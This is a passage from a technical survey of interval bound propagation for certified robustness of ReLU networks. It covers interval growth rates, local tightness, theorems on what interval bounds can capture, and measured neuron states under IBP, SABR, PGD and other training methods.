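Müller and colleagues argue that symmetry is realistic only at initialisation, because trained networks tend to have more inactive neurons than active ones. They define a layer's growth rate as its mean output radius divided by its input radius. An affine layer's growth rate doesn't depend on the input radius, and they found it was between 10 and 100 for most layers. A ReLU layer's growth rate is at most 1 and can change with the input radius.

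At very small radii, almost every neuron is stable. Active neurons keep their full radius and inactive ones lose all of it, so the growth rate equals the share of active neurons. At very large radii, almost every neuron is unstable and its centre is small compared with its radius, so the growth rate approaches one half. If fewer than half of the neurons are active at very small radii, the growth rate must rise towards one half as the radius increases.

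Müller and colleagues' lemma describes what happens in between. If every interval's radius increases by a small amount, an active neuron's output radius increases by the same amount. An unstable neuron's output radius increases by half as much, because only its upper end moves. An inactive neuron's output radius stays at 0. The slope of the mean output radius is therefore

slope = share of active neurons + ½ · share of unstable neurons.

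The active, inactive and unstable shares add up to 1, so this equals ½ + ½ · (share active − share inactive). At a given radius, the slope therefore depends only on the difference between the active and inactive shares.

The slope changes when neurons change state. As δ grows, some inactive neurons with centres near −δ become unstable, which raises the slope, and some active neurons with centres near δ become unstable, which lowers it. If p is the probability density of the centres, the curvature is

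curvature = ½ [p(−δ) − p(δ)].

The theorem follows from this formula. If every negative centre is more likely than its positive mirror image, the curvature is positive at every radius and the mean output radius grows faster than linearly, so doubling the input radius more than doubles it. If positive centres are more likely, the curvature is negative and growth is slower than linear. If the centres are distributed symmetrically about zero, the curvature is zero and the slope is constant at one half, as in Shi and colleagues' result.

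In a simple case one can write out the whole curve. Müller and colleagues spread the centres evenly over each side of zero, with density a on the negative side and b on the positive side. The mean output radius is then

δ² (a − b)/4 + δ b/(a + b),

as long as δ is no larger than the largest centre. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, the centres run from −1 to 1, and a quarter of them are positive. The growth rate is ¼ for tiny intervals and rises steadily to ⅜ at δ = 1, where every neuron is unstable.

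Müller and colleagues illustrate the theorem with normally distributed centres (mean −1, standard deviation 0.5). The table gives the results at three radii for this distribution and for its mirror image, which has mean +1.

| Input radius | Unstable neurons | Mean output radius, centres around −1 | Mean output radius, centres around +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.021 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.900 |
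| 2 | 98% | 0.502 | 1.498 |

With centres around −1, doubling the input radius δ from 0.5 to 1 makes the mean output radius 4.8 times as large, and doubling δ again multiplies the mean output radius by 5. The slope at δ = 1 is 0.25, so linear extrapolation from there gives 0.350 at δ = 2, but the actual value is 0.502. The ratio of mean output radius to input radius rises from 0.04 to 0.25 over the table and would eventually approach one half.

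The two distributions have the same share of unstable neurons at every δ, but their mean output radii differ by a factor of 23 at δ = 0.5 and by a factor of 3 at δ = 2. Within each column, the unstable share rises with the mean output radius only because both increase with δ.

Knowing the shares of all three states helps more, but calculating the average width correctly also requires the average centre of the unstable neurons. If unstable neurons are assumed to keep half of their radius, while active neurons keep all of theirs, the estimates for centres around −1 are 0.040, 0.250 and 0.977 at the three radii. These are about two to two and a half times the correct values, because most of the unstable neurons have negative centres and so keep less than half of their radius.

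The effect compounds over several layers. Suppose two ReLU layers both have centres distributed around −1 as in the table, with an affine layer between them that multiplies every radius by 10. An input radius of 0.5 becomes 0.021 after the first ReLU layer, 0.21 after the affine layer and about 0.005 after the second ReLU layer. An input radius of 1 becomes 0.100, then 1.00, and finally about 0.099. Doubling the input radius makes the final radius about 18 times as large. Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's advantage over IBP training to this effect, because running IBP on a box of radius λε reduces the final radius by much more than the factor λ.

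Müller and colleagues' measurements of the loss computed from IBP bounds mostly agree. In a network trained with IBP, the loss grew exponentially with the size of the box over a wide range. In a PGD-trained network it grew only slightly faster than linearly, which they attribute to the large share of unstable neurons, especially in later layers. A neuron that is already unstable has an output radius of (c + δ)/2, which is linear in δ. The growth is faster than linear only while inactive neurons are still becoming unstable. So having many unstable neurons makes the bounds less sensitive to the size of the box, even when the bounds are very loose.

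### The shift in an unstable neuron's centre

As with neuron B in the first section, an unstable ReLU also moves the centre of its interval. For a stable neuron, the centre after the ReLU is just the ReLU of the centre before it. An unstable neuron's output interval runs from 0 to c + δ, so its centre is (c + δ)/2, whereas the ReLU of c is c or 0. The difference is

shift = (δ − |c|)/2

for either sign of c. The shift is always upward and is largest at c = 0, where it is half the input radius.

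These shifts can add up, as in the sum network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At x = 0, the middle of the input interval, the network outputs 0, but each neuron's centre shifts up by 0.5, so the IBP interval [0, 2] is centred at 1. In the difference network, ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b), the two shifts are equal and cancel. When its neurons are unstable, the output interval is correctly centred at 0 but too wide, because the true output is always 0. The sign of the weight that follows a shift determines whether the shift raises or lowers a later centre.

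The shift matters for how Müller and colleagues interpret the IBP loss. For a wrong class, the loss depends on the upper bound of that class's logit minus the correct class's, which is the interval's centre plus its radius. They treat the radius as a measure of robustness and the centre as a measure of accuracy, since without the shift the centre would be the network's output at the middle of the box. This split is exact only if no neuron is unstable. They consider the error small because certifiably trained networks have few unstable neurons, which measurements confirm.

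When unstable neurons are common, the error can be large. With the normal distribution around −1, applying the ReLU to the centres gives an average of 0.004, but at δ = 2 the average centre of the output intervals is 0.502, over a hundred times larger. The centres of the clipped intervals then depend mostly on the size of the input region rather than on the values the network computes.

### Local tightness

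Even when the average width is correct, finding how much of it is error requires the optimal box, which is easy to calculate for a network without ReLUs but generally intractable for a ReLU network. Mao and colleagues avoid the problem by considering an extremely small region around an input x₀. Unless some pre-activation at x₀ is exactly zero, every neuron keeps the same state throughout a small enough region, so no neuron is unstable and the network is linear there.

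For a network with one hidden layer, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active at x₀ and a 0 for each inactive one. For a small enough ε, the radii are

optimal radius = |W₂ D W₁| ε  
IBP radius = |W₂| D |W₁| ε,

where ε stands for a vector with the same value in every coordinate. Local tightness is the first radius divided by the second, calculated separately for each output. Deeper networks have one such matrix D after each hidden layer. The zeros in D remove every path through an inactive neuron from both products, so inactive neurons contribute neither true variation nor error.

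Local tightness does not account for errors that arise when neurons become unstable. At x₀ = 0.5, the sum network has one active and one inactive neuron, its local tightness is 1, and IBP is exact for any ε up to 0.5. With ε = 1, x ranges over [−0.5, 1.5] and the true output range is [0, 1.5], but IBP gives [0, 2], so the actual tightness is 0.75.

Mao and colleagues tested how closely local tightness approximates exact tightness, which they computed with mixed-integer programming for small three-layer convolutional networks. For networks trained on handwritten digits at ε = 0.05, the error was less than 0.5% at radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the error was below 0.3% for a PGD-trained network, while local tightness was about 1.2% too high for an IBP-trained one. They justify the approximation on the grounds that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and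 at the radii usually studied. That is true of certifiably trained networks, but in large PGD-trained networks most neurons are unstable under IBP bounds, so the only evidence for the approximation there comes from the small networks.

### Why ReLUs make a random network √2 times tighter

Start with two random weight matrices and no ReLU, and let all weights be independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Between any input and any output there are d paths, one through each of the d hidden neurons. The strength of a path is the product of its two weights. IBP adds up the absolute strengths, so its radius grows in proportion to d. The optimal radius uses the absolute value of the signed sum, in which positive and negative paths partly cancel, so it grows only in proportion to √d. Mao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the ratio of the two average radii, which for large d is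 close to

√(π/(2d)).

At d = 500 this is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. For deeper networks they prove that tightness falls at least exponentially with depth. With six weight matrices and at least 500 neurons in every hidden layer, tightness is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002.

We now consider local tightness at a nonzero input when a ReLU follows the hidden layer. Each hidden neuron is active with probability one half, because flipping the signs of all its incoming weights gives an equally likely set of weights and switches the neuron's state. The flip leaves the weights' absolute values unchanged, so those values are independent of the state. The ReLU therefore removes about half of the paths, regardless of their strength.

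The IBP radius is a sum of positive terms, so it falls to one half, as in Shi and colleagues' calculation. The optimal radius grows with the square root of the number of paths, so it falls only to 1/√2, or about 71%. Tightness, the optimal radius divided by the IBP radius, therefore rises by a factor of √2. This makes a random ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons as tight as a random linear network with 250. Its tightness is 0.079, compared with 0.056 for a linear network with 500 hidden neurons, and its IBP box is still about 13 times too wide.

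The factor approaches √2 as the hidden layer gets wider. With a single hidden neuron, no terms can cancel, so tightness is 1 with or without the ReLU and the factor is 1. With two hidden neurons the factor is about 1.14, and with 500 it is within 0.1% of √2. In simulations with images of handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues measured a factor of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the theoretical 1.414. The convolutional network doesn't fully meet the assumptions because its neurons share weights.

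The paper's 2024 conference version gave a short argument for √2 and did not mention the limit. The current version states the result as a limit and gives a full proof with a formula for finite widths. It also reports that all its theoretical results and proofs are formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that the code is public.

### What the independence assumptions leave out

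All of these averages assume that some quantities vary independently of each other, but training can make them dependent. Shi and colleagues' growth formula, for example, assumes that a layer's weights are independent of the widths of the intervals they multiply. In the first example, the layer with centres at 1 and −1 had output radii of 0.1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones. If the next layer's large weights all multiplied the outputs of inactive neurons, hardly any width would get through, and if they all multiplied the outputs of active neurons, the next radius would be up to twice what the average suggests. Random weights have no such pattern, but training can create one because it adjusts all layers together.

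Müller and colleagues' theorem assumes a distribution of centres but not random weights, so it can describe a trained layer. However, it also assumes that every interval in the layer has the same radius, whereas real radii vary between neurons and may depend on the centres. Multiplying the layers' average growth rates to get the whole network's growth also ignores any link between a neuron's output radius and the weights that follow it.

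The √2 result depends most heavily on the independence of the two weight matrices. An active neuron's incoming weights tend to match the signs of the input coordinates, so their signs are not random. The path strengths still have random signs if the outgoing weights are random and independent of the incoming ones. Training, however, adapts the outgoing weights to the incoming ones. The paths through the active neurons may then mostly agree in sign, which makes IBP nearly exact, or mostly cancel, which makes it very loose. The difference network shows both extremes when its two identical neurons are active, with a local tightness of 0 if the output subtracts them and 1 if it adds them.

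## Theorems on what interval bounds can and cannot capture

Averages over random layers describe typical weights. Another group of results asks how tight the bounds can be if one may choose the weights freely. Two networks can compute the same function and have very different IBP bounds. Take the ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

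1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)  
ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first network and the true range, [0, 1], for the second. Two neurons in the first network cancel once x passes 1, but IBP does not capture that cancellation. In the second, a ReLU cuts off everything below 0.

### Approximating any continuous function

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that a good network always exists if a small error is acceptable. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network n such that for every box B in the region,

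[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP interval of n on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. The same network works for all boxes. A single point is a box of zero width, so n also stays within δ of f everywhere.

The guarantee bounds absolute error. On a box where f varies by much less than δ, the IBP interval may still be about 2δ wide, so the tightness ratio can be close to zero.

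The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. A slice contributes nothing where f lies below it, its full height where f lies above it, and part of its height where f lies within it. Adding all the slices to the minimum of f gives f. The network computes the same sum, using one subnetwork per slice with an output between 0 and 1.

To build a subnetwork, the proof lays a grid over the input region, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 from one grid point to the next. It then collects the boxes that have corners on the grid and on which f stays above the slice. Each box gets a "bump", a small network whose output is 1 inside the box and falls to 0 before the neighbouring grid points.

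A bump takes the minimum of several ramps, two per input coordinate, and each ramp stops at 1 because it passes through the clip 1 − ReLU(1 − z). ReLUs can compute a minimum:

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

Here, if x and y both lie in [0, 1], IBP gives [−1, 1] for their minimum, which really lies in [0, 1]. All of the error is at the lower end, and a final ReLU removes it. IBP's upper bound for the minimum never exceeds the average of the two inputs' upper bounds, so it is at most 1.

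The ramps are also steep enough to make the bump exactly 0 further from the box. With one input, a ramp drops by 4 per grid step, so it is −3 one step outside the box. Averaging this with the other ramp's 1 gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

Several boxes can overlap, so the sum of their bumps can be much larger than 1. Each slice therefore ends with another clip, 1 − ReLU(1 − sum). Suppose B lies inside one of the collected boxes. That box's bump has the interval [1, 1], and the others can only add to it, so the sum has an interval [1, 1 + p] for some p ≥ 0. The clipping neuron's pre-activation interval is then [−p, 0], so the neuron is stably inactive and the clip's output interval is [1, 1] however large p is.

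When the network adds up the slices, those well below l contribute exactly their full height and those well above u contribute exactly 0. Slices that f crosses completely within B range from 0 to 1, so their intervals are exact. Adding these intervals loses nothing, because the slices have the same positive weight and switch on in order as f rises. Only two slices near each end can have inexact bounds, each off by at most δ/2, which gives the error of δ at each end.

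The construction can require a very large network. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels and a grid with ten steps per pixel, more than 10¹³⁶⁴ boxes have corners on the grid, and a slice could need a bump for a large share of them.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, from which one can build an increasing function that levels off at both ends. It also proves that no efficient construction exists, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP. IBP is fast, so if one could quickly convert any network into an equivalent with nearly exact interval bounds, one could quickly estimate any network's output range. But under the same assumption, estimating the range of networks with outputs between 0 and 1 is harder than NP-complete problems if the error must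 be below ½. An error of ½ is trivial to achieve by always answering ½.

### Functions that leave a value and return to it

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit on the exactness of IBP that holds for any choice of weights. Let f be a ReLU network that maps every point of a closed, bounded and non-empty set N to the same output y, and let H be the smallest box containing N. Then some box M strictly inside H has an IBP output that contains y, where "strictly inside" means that M excludes both endpoints of H in every coordinate where H has positive width.

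If f never takes the value y on M, IBP is not exact there. For example, subtracting the sum network's output from 1 gives 1 − |x|, which is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, so H is [−1, 1]. On M = [−½, ½], the true range of 1 − |x| is [½, 1], but IBP gives [0, 1].

The error arises in the addition step. At x = −1 and x = 1 the two neurons output (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both pairs sum to 1. The midpoint (½, ½) also sums to 1, and IBP can reach it from a smaller input box because it lets the two neurons vary independently. The general proof applies this argument backwards through the layers, showing that any box strictly inside the hull of a layer's outputs lies within the IBP image of some box strictly inside the hull of its inputs.

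The theorem does not imply that IBP is imprecise for a function that never decreases. If such a function has the same value at −1 and 1, it also has that value everywhere in between, so the IBP output should contain it.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev apply the theorem to three data points: −2 and 2 with a negative label, and 0 with a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could in principle be correct for every perturbation radius below 1. By continuity, the output of such a classifier must be 0 at −1 and 1. The theorem then gives a box strictly between −1 and 1 on which the output is positive but the IBP interval includes 0. The published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), presents this as a paradox, since every dataset has a network that classifies it robustly, yet IBP cannot prove this robustness even for some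 very simple datasets.

A small network shows how this fits with the approximation theorem:

0.5 − ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(x + 1.1)) − ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(1.1 − x))

It outputs 0.5 for x between −0.9 and 0.9, falls to 0 at −1 and 1, and outputs −0.5 for x below −1.1 or above 1.1. The table gives its bounds for boxes centred at 0.

| Radius | State of the two outer neurons | True range | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|---|
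| 0.9 | both stably inactive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.94 | both unstable | [0.3, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| 0.95 | both unstable | [0.25, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| 0.98 | both unstable | [0.1, 0.5] | [−0.3, 0.5] |

Up to a radius of 0.9, the outer neurons are inactive and IBP is exact. Beyond that, IBP counts both as active at once, as it did in the sum network, and it stops proving the label at 0.95. Making the ramps ten times steeper moves this limit to 0.995. For any radius below 1, there is a network that IBP can certify at all three points, but no single network works for every radius below 1.

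The clip after the first layer matters for this result. Mirman, Baader and Vechev also consider networks with one hidden layer and points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels 1 and −1. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine for α = 0.5), no such network can output the correct label at every point and also let IBP prove the sign out to radius α. Each new change of direction in the network's function adds interval width that no later ReLU can remove. With a second hidden layer the limit disappears, because one can place a clipped step halfway between each pair of neighbouring points, and all the steps are then constant across every box that must be certified.

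### Functions with exact bounds on every box

A ReLU network with a single input can represent a piecewise linear function with exact IBP bounds on every box if and only if the function is monotone. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that monotone functions qualify by adding up two-ReLU step functions like the one that IBP bounds exactly in the hand calculations. A continuous function that is not monotone must move away from some value and come back to it, and Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove that IBP bounds for any network representing such a function are inexact on some box.

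The table shows whether every piecewise linear function of one input in a class has a network with exact bounds on all boxes.

| Class | IBP | DeepPoly or triangle | Joint relaxation of a whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | yes | yes | yes |
| Convex | no | yes | yes |
| All | no | open in the 2023 paper | yes |

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds for max(x, y), which is monotone and convex. One network that computes it is y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie in [0, 1], the chord gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1, and IBP gives an upper bound of 2.

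Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every input box. Near some point on the line x = y, every ReLU in the network either switches exactly on that line or does not switch at all. The network can therefore be simplified there to y + ReLU(x − y) without loosening its triangle bounds, and the triangle bounds of y + ReLU(x − y) are not exact. IBP is never tighter than the triangle relaxation, so its bounds are not exact either.

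Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that a joint relaxation gives a tighter bound on the same network. It relaxes the unstable neuron together with the stable neuron that carries y, which adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y and gives the correct upper bound of 1. An earlier method that groups only unstable neurons still gives 1.5, because this network has only one unstable neuron. The joint relaxation is tighter because it keeps the relation between the unstable neuron and a stable one, which a count of unstable neurons would leave out.

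They also prove that, for any piecewise linear function and any one input region, some ReLU network computes the function there and has exact bounds under the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation. The proof adds a subnetwork that clips the output to its true minimum and maximum, so one must know these values before building the network. They contrast this with a negative result for single-neuron relaxations, but that result requires exactness on every box. On one fixed region, the same clip makes IBP exact as well. For max(x, y), clipping to [0, 1] gives the right interval when both inputs range over [0, 1], but when both range over [0, 0.5] it gives [0, 1] instead of [0, 0.5].

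Their negative result is broader than the layer-by-layer example in the hand calculations. Even a relaxation that describes several consecutive layers jointly can have an arbitrarily large error, as long as it spans at most a fixed fraction, below 100%, of the network's layers. The proof inserts layers that leave their input unchanged between two parts of a network until the parts are too far apart for the relaxation to describe jointly.

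All of these limits assume real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove that for any function rounded to floating-point values, some network computes it exactly and has exact interval bounds on every box between −1 and 1. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because a function on finitely many points can jump from positive to negative without passing through 0. Their theorem holds even without a ReLU or any other non-linear activation, since rounding errors make the affine layers slightly non-linear.

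### Paths that share a sign

For two affine layers with no ReLU between them, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every box if and only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have strengths of opposite sign. A path's strength is the product of its two weights, so the condition means that paths never cancel each other.

If no weight is zero, the condition requires the sign of each entry in the product matrix W₂W₁ to equal a sign assigned to its output times a sign assigned to its input. This leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d matrix free, or 19 of 100 for d = 10. Any two outputs must then respond in the same direction to every input, or in opposite directions to every input.

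With a ReLU between the layers and a region small enough that no neuron changes state, only paths through active neurons have to agree, as in the definition of local tightness. Suppose three hidden neurons connect one input to one output with path strengths 3, 2 and −2.

| Inactive neuron | True radius | IBP radius | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3ε | 7ε | 0.43 |
| the one with strength −2 | 5ε | 5ε | 1 |
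| the one with strength 3 | 0 | 4ε | 0 |

The number of inactive neurons alone does not determine how tight the bounds are, even when no neuron is unstable. One inactive neuron can make the bounds exact or useless, depending on which neuron it is.

With one hidden layer, interval bounds on an output are exact if increasing any one input moves the contributions of all the neurons that are not inactive in the same direction, even when some of those neurons are unstable. One corner of the input box then minimises every contribution and the opposite corner maximises every contribution, so adding the intervals gives the output's exact range.

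### Existence and training

Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude from their theorem that for any trained network, there is another that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify about as well as a complete verifier certifies the original. On their view, if training doesn't find such a network, either the architecture is too small or the optimiser has failed. But in their proof they set the weights by hand from a complete description of f, and the resulting networks are astronomically large for images. The proof gives no reason to expect that such a network of ordinary size exists or that gradient descent would find it.

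Mirman, Baader and Vechev suggest that their impossibility theorem explains why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60% in 2021, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point example supports this only weakly, because it requires proofs for every radius up to the point where regions with different labels touch, whereas benchmarks use a fixed radius. If the regions of that radius around differently labelled images don't touch, some continuous function separates them with a margin, and the approximation theorem gives a network that IBP certifies on all of them. The gap would then have to come from network size, the training procedure or the difficulty of generalising to new images, none of which the impossibility theorem covers.

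## Neuron states measured in trained networks

The existence theorems give little information about the weights that gradient descent finds, so this section covers measurements of trained networks. Researchers count active, inactive and unstable neurons, and a few also measure tightness. Networks with fewer unstable neurons tend to have tighter IBP bounds, but much of the looseness remains even when no neuron is unstable.

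### How researchers count neuron states

The number of neurons counted as unstable depends on the bounding method, the perturbation radius, the images and how the counts are averaged over layers. IBP overcounts unstable neurons from the second layer onwards because its bounds are loose there, and linear methods such as CROWN usually count fewer.

Under IBP, increasing the radius can add unstable neurons but never remove any, because the intervals for a larger region contain those for a smaller one. Counts of unstable neurons are therefore comparable only at the same radius.

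Whether a study averages over neurons or over layers matters because layers differ in size. Many of these studies use CNN7, a network with seven affine layers, the first five of them convolutional. On CIFAR-10 its six ReLU layers have about 230,000 neurons. The first two contain 57% of them, and the last contains 512, or 0.2%. If every neuron in the last layer became unstable, an average over neurons would rise by at most 0.2 percentage points, but an average over layers could rise by almost 17. Müller and colleagues describe their figures as an average over all layers and test images, which could mean either kind.

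### Neuron states by training method

Müller and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with IBP, SABR and PGD, and used IBP bounds at ε = 2/255 to label the neurons' states. They also recorded which neurons were active on the unperturbed image.

| Training | Active on the image itself | Stably active | Stably inactive | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
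| PGD | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

The PGD-trained network has 56 times as many unstable neurons as the IBP-trained one and 18 times as many as the SABR-trained one. On the unperturbed image, the PGD and SABR networks have almost the same share of active neurons.

About two thirds of the unstable neurons in the PGD network are inactive on the original image. In the table, 36.5% of this network's neurons are active on the image and 15.2% are stably active, so 21.3% are active on the image but unstable over the region. By the same subtraction, 44.2% are inactive on the image but unstable over the region. In the IBP network, each of these two groups makes up about 0.6% of neurons.

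Müller and colleagues computed each network's loss from IBP bounds. The loss rose exponentially with box size in the SABR and IBP networks, but not in the PGD network. Over the full region, the SABR network's loss was much higher than the IBP network's, although fewer than 4% of the SABR network's neurons were unstable. Each of these two networks was easy to bound at the box size used in its training. On a box with 5% of the full radius, the size used in SABR training, the SABR network's loss was well below the IBP network's loss on the full region.

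### Measured tightness

Mao and colleagues measured local tightness on CIFAR-10 for five training methods: PGD, IBP, SABR, COLT and IBP-R. COLT combines adversarial training with a relaxation more precise than boxes, and IBP-R adds a weak penalty based on IBP bounds to adversarial training.

| Training | Tightness, trained at 2/255 | Tightness, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 |
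| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

At 2/255, the IBP box is about 1,000 times too wide for the PGD network, 5.5 times too wide for the SABR network and 1.25 times too wide for the IBP network. Making the box tighter reduces accuracy. At the same radius, the PGD network classifies 81.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 63.0% for the IBP network.

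These networks have four layers, whereas the neuron states above come from the seven-layer CNN7. When Mao and colleagues varied the depth of IBP-trained networks from 3 to 13 layers, tightness fell quickly up to 7 layers and then rose again. The exact values in the two tables are therefore not directly comparable, although the large differences between training methods probably carry over.

SABR's tightness rises from 0.182 to 0.950 between the two radii. Mao and colleagues traced this to the size of the box the network trains on, λε. They trained three-layer networks with many perturbation radii ε and three values of λ, and tightness followed λε much more closely than ε alone. Tightness rose to 0.98 at the largest radii with either SABR or IBP training, but barely changed with PGD training.

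Networks did not need tight bounds to reach high certified accuracy. In CNN7 at 2/255, lowering λ from 1 loosened the SABR bounds but improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. A strong verifier can prove these networks robust even though their IBP bounds are loose.

### How far the exact check reaches

Local tightness describes an extremely small region, so it needs checking at the radii that people use. Comparison with mixed-integer programming showed small errors (see the section on average widths), but only for three-layer networks. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 check was 0.01, or 2.55/255, although Mao and colleagues describe it as larger than 8/255. The check therefore covers the 2/255 column of the table but not the 8/255 column.

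Local tightness may also be inaccurate for large PGD-trained networks, where so many neurons are unstable. The average interval width after a ReLU layer grows at a rate that starts at the layer's share of active neurons, about 0.365 for the PGD-trained CNN7, and approaches one half at very large radii. As a rough estimate, if these averages held in all six ReLU layers, the IBP radius per unit of ε would be up to (0.5/0.365)⁶ ≈ 7 times what local tightness assumes. The true output radius can change too, so the net error could go either way. Even a sevenfold error would leave the PGD network's local tightness of 0.001 far below SABR's 0.182.

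### What the unstable count misses

IBP, SABR and PGD training have the same order in both tables, and the methods with more unstable neurons have lower tightness. However, there are only three methods, and many other properties of the networks would give the same order.

Unstable neurons do not fully explain loose interval bounds. Local tightness describes a region so small that no neuron is unstable, yet it ranges from 0.001 for PGD training to 0.803 for IBP training. These differences can only come from the affine layers, which add up widths that should cancel between paths through active neurons. Unstable neurons may loosen the bounds further at larger radii, but the PGD network's bounds are already very loose without them.

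The number of active neurons does not explain the difference either. SABR and PGD training left 35.9% and 36.5% of CNN7's neurons active on the image, but the four-layer SABR network is 180 times as tight as the four-layer PGD network. The networks must differ in the signs and sizes of the weights along their active paths, which determine how much those paths should cancel.

Average weight sizes can also mislead. Müller and colleagues list the mean growth rate of every affine layer, assuming that all incoming intervals are equally wide. Multiplying the seven rates gives about 350 million for the PGD network, 19 million for the IBP network and 170,000 for the SABR network. By this measure the SABR network should have much narrower bounds than the IBP network, but its loss over the full region was much higher. One possible reason is that many of the IBP network's large weights multiply the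 outputs of inactive neurons, which have no width. The loss also depends on the margin between the correct logit and the wrong ones, which may be larger in the IBP network.

### Six certified training methods

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training, compares two estimates of the share of unstable neurons in CNN7 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbation radius 2/255. The upper estimate is the share that IBP labels unstable. The lower estimate is the share that changes state across 50 random points from each input region.

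CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. TAPS uses IBP in the first part of the network and a PGD attack in the rest. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes. The last column gives the share of test images that IBP alone can certify.

| Training | Unstable, sampled | Unstable, IBP labels | Accuracy | Certified by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% | 67.49% | 54.22% |
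| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% | 67.60% | 49.92% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% | 74.44% | 28.22% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% | 77.86% | 12.12% |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% | 77.05% | 0.72% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% | 78.82% | 0.62% |

The share of neurons that IBP labels unstable roughly predicts the share of images that IBP certifies (last column). TAPS and CROWN-IBP have almost identical unstable shares, yet IBP certifies 28% of images for TAPS and 50% for CROWN-IBP. STAPS has slightly fewer unstable neurons than SABR, but IBP certifies almost no images for it. The unstable share measured by sampling varies even less, from 0.97% to 1.53%, while the share of images that IBP certifies falls from 54% to below 1%.

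In the benchmark, Mao and colleagues describe the sampled share as very close to the IBP share for certified models. That description fits the IBP-trained network, but for MTL-IBP the IBP share is more than twice the sampled share. Some of this gap must come from neurons that IBP mislabels, and some from neurons that the samples miss.

The samples can miss many unstable neurons. For example, suppose a first-layer neuron takes 27 inputs, a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, with weights of equal size. It reaches its highest value only when every input is at the end of its interval that raises the neuron's value. In a random sample the inputs move independently and their effects mostly cancel, so the highest of 50 samples typically gets only about 30% of the way from the original value to the true maximum. A neuron that switches only near its extreme values would look stable in the samples, although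 IBP correctly labels it unstable. The true share therefore lies between the two columns.

Sampling also shows a smaller gap between adversarially trained and IBP-trained networks. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the benchmark found about three times as many unstable neurons after EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, as after IBP training. When Müller and colleagues labelled neurons using IBP, PGD training gave 56 times as many as IBP training. The datasets and attacks differ, and sampling undercounts unstable neurons in both networks, but the smaller gap suggests that loose bounds account for a large part of the 65.5% figure.

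When the benchmark used a complete verifier, fewer unstable neurons did not mean higher certified accuracy. MTL-IBP had the most unstable neurons of the six methods and the highest certified accuracy, 64.41%, while IBP training had the fewest and reached 55.99%. On both digits and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose as tightness fell at the smaller radii, but there was no clear relationship at the larger radii. The share of active neurons did not reliably predict accuracy either. On digits at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active neurons than IBP training but higher ordinary and certified accuracy.

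### Prediction and cause

An association between unstable neurons and loose bounds could arise because instability makes intervals wider, because wide intervals make neurons look unstable, or because training changes both.

A neuron passes more interval width to the next layer when it is unstable than when it is inactive. In the PGD-trained CNN7, however, about a third of the unstable neurons are active on the unperturbed image, and clipping reduces the width these neurons pass on.

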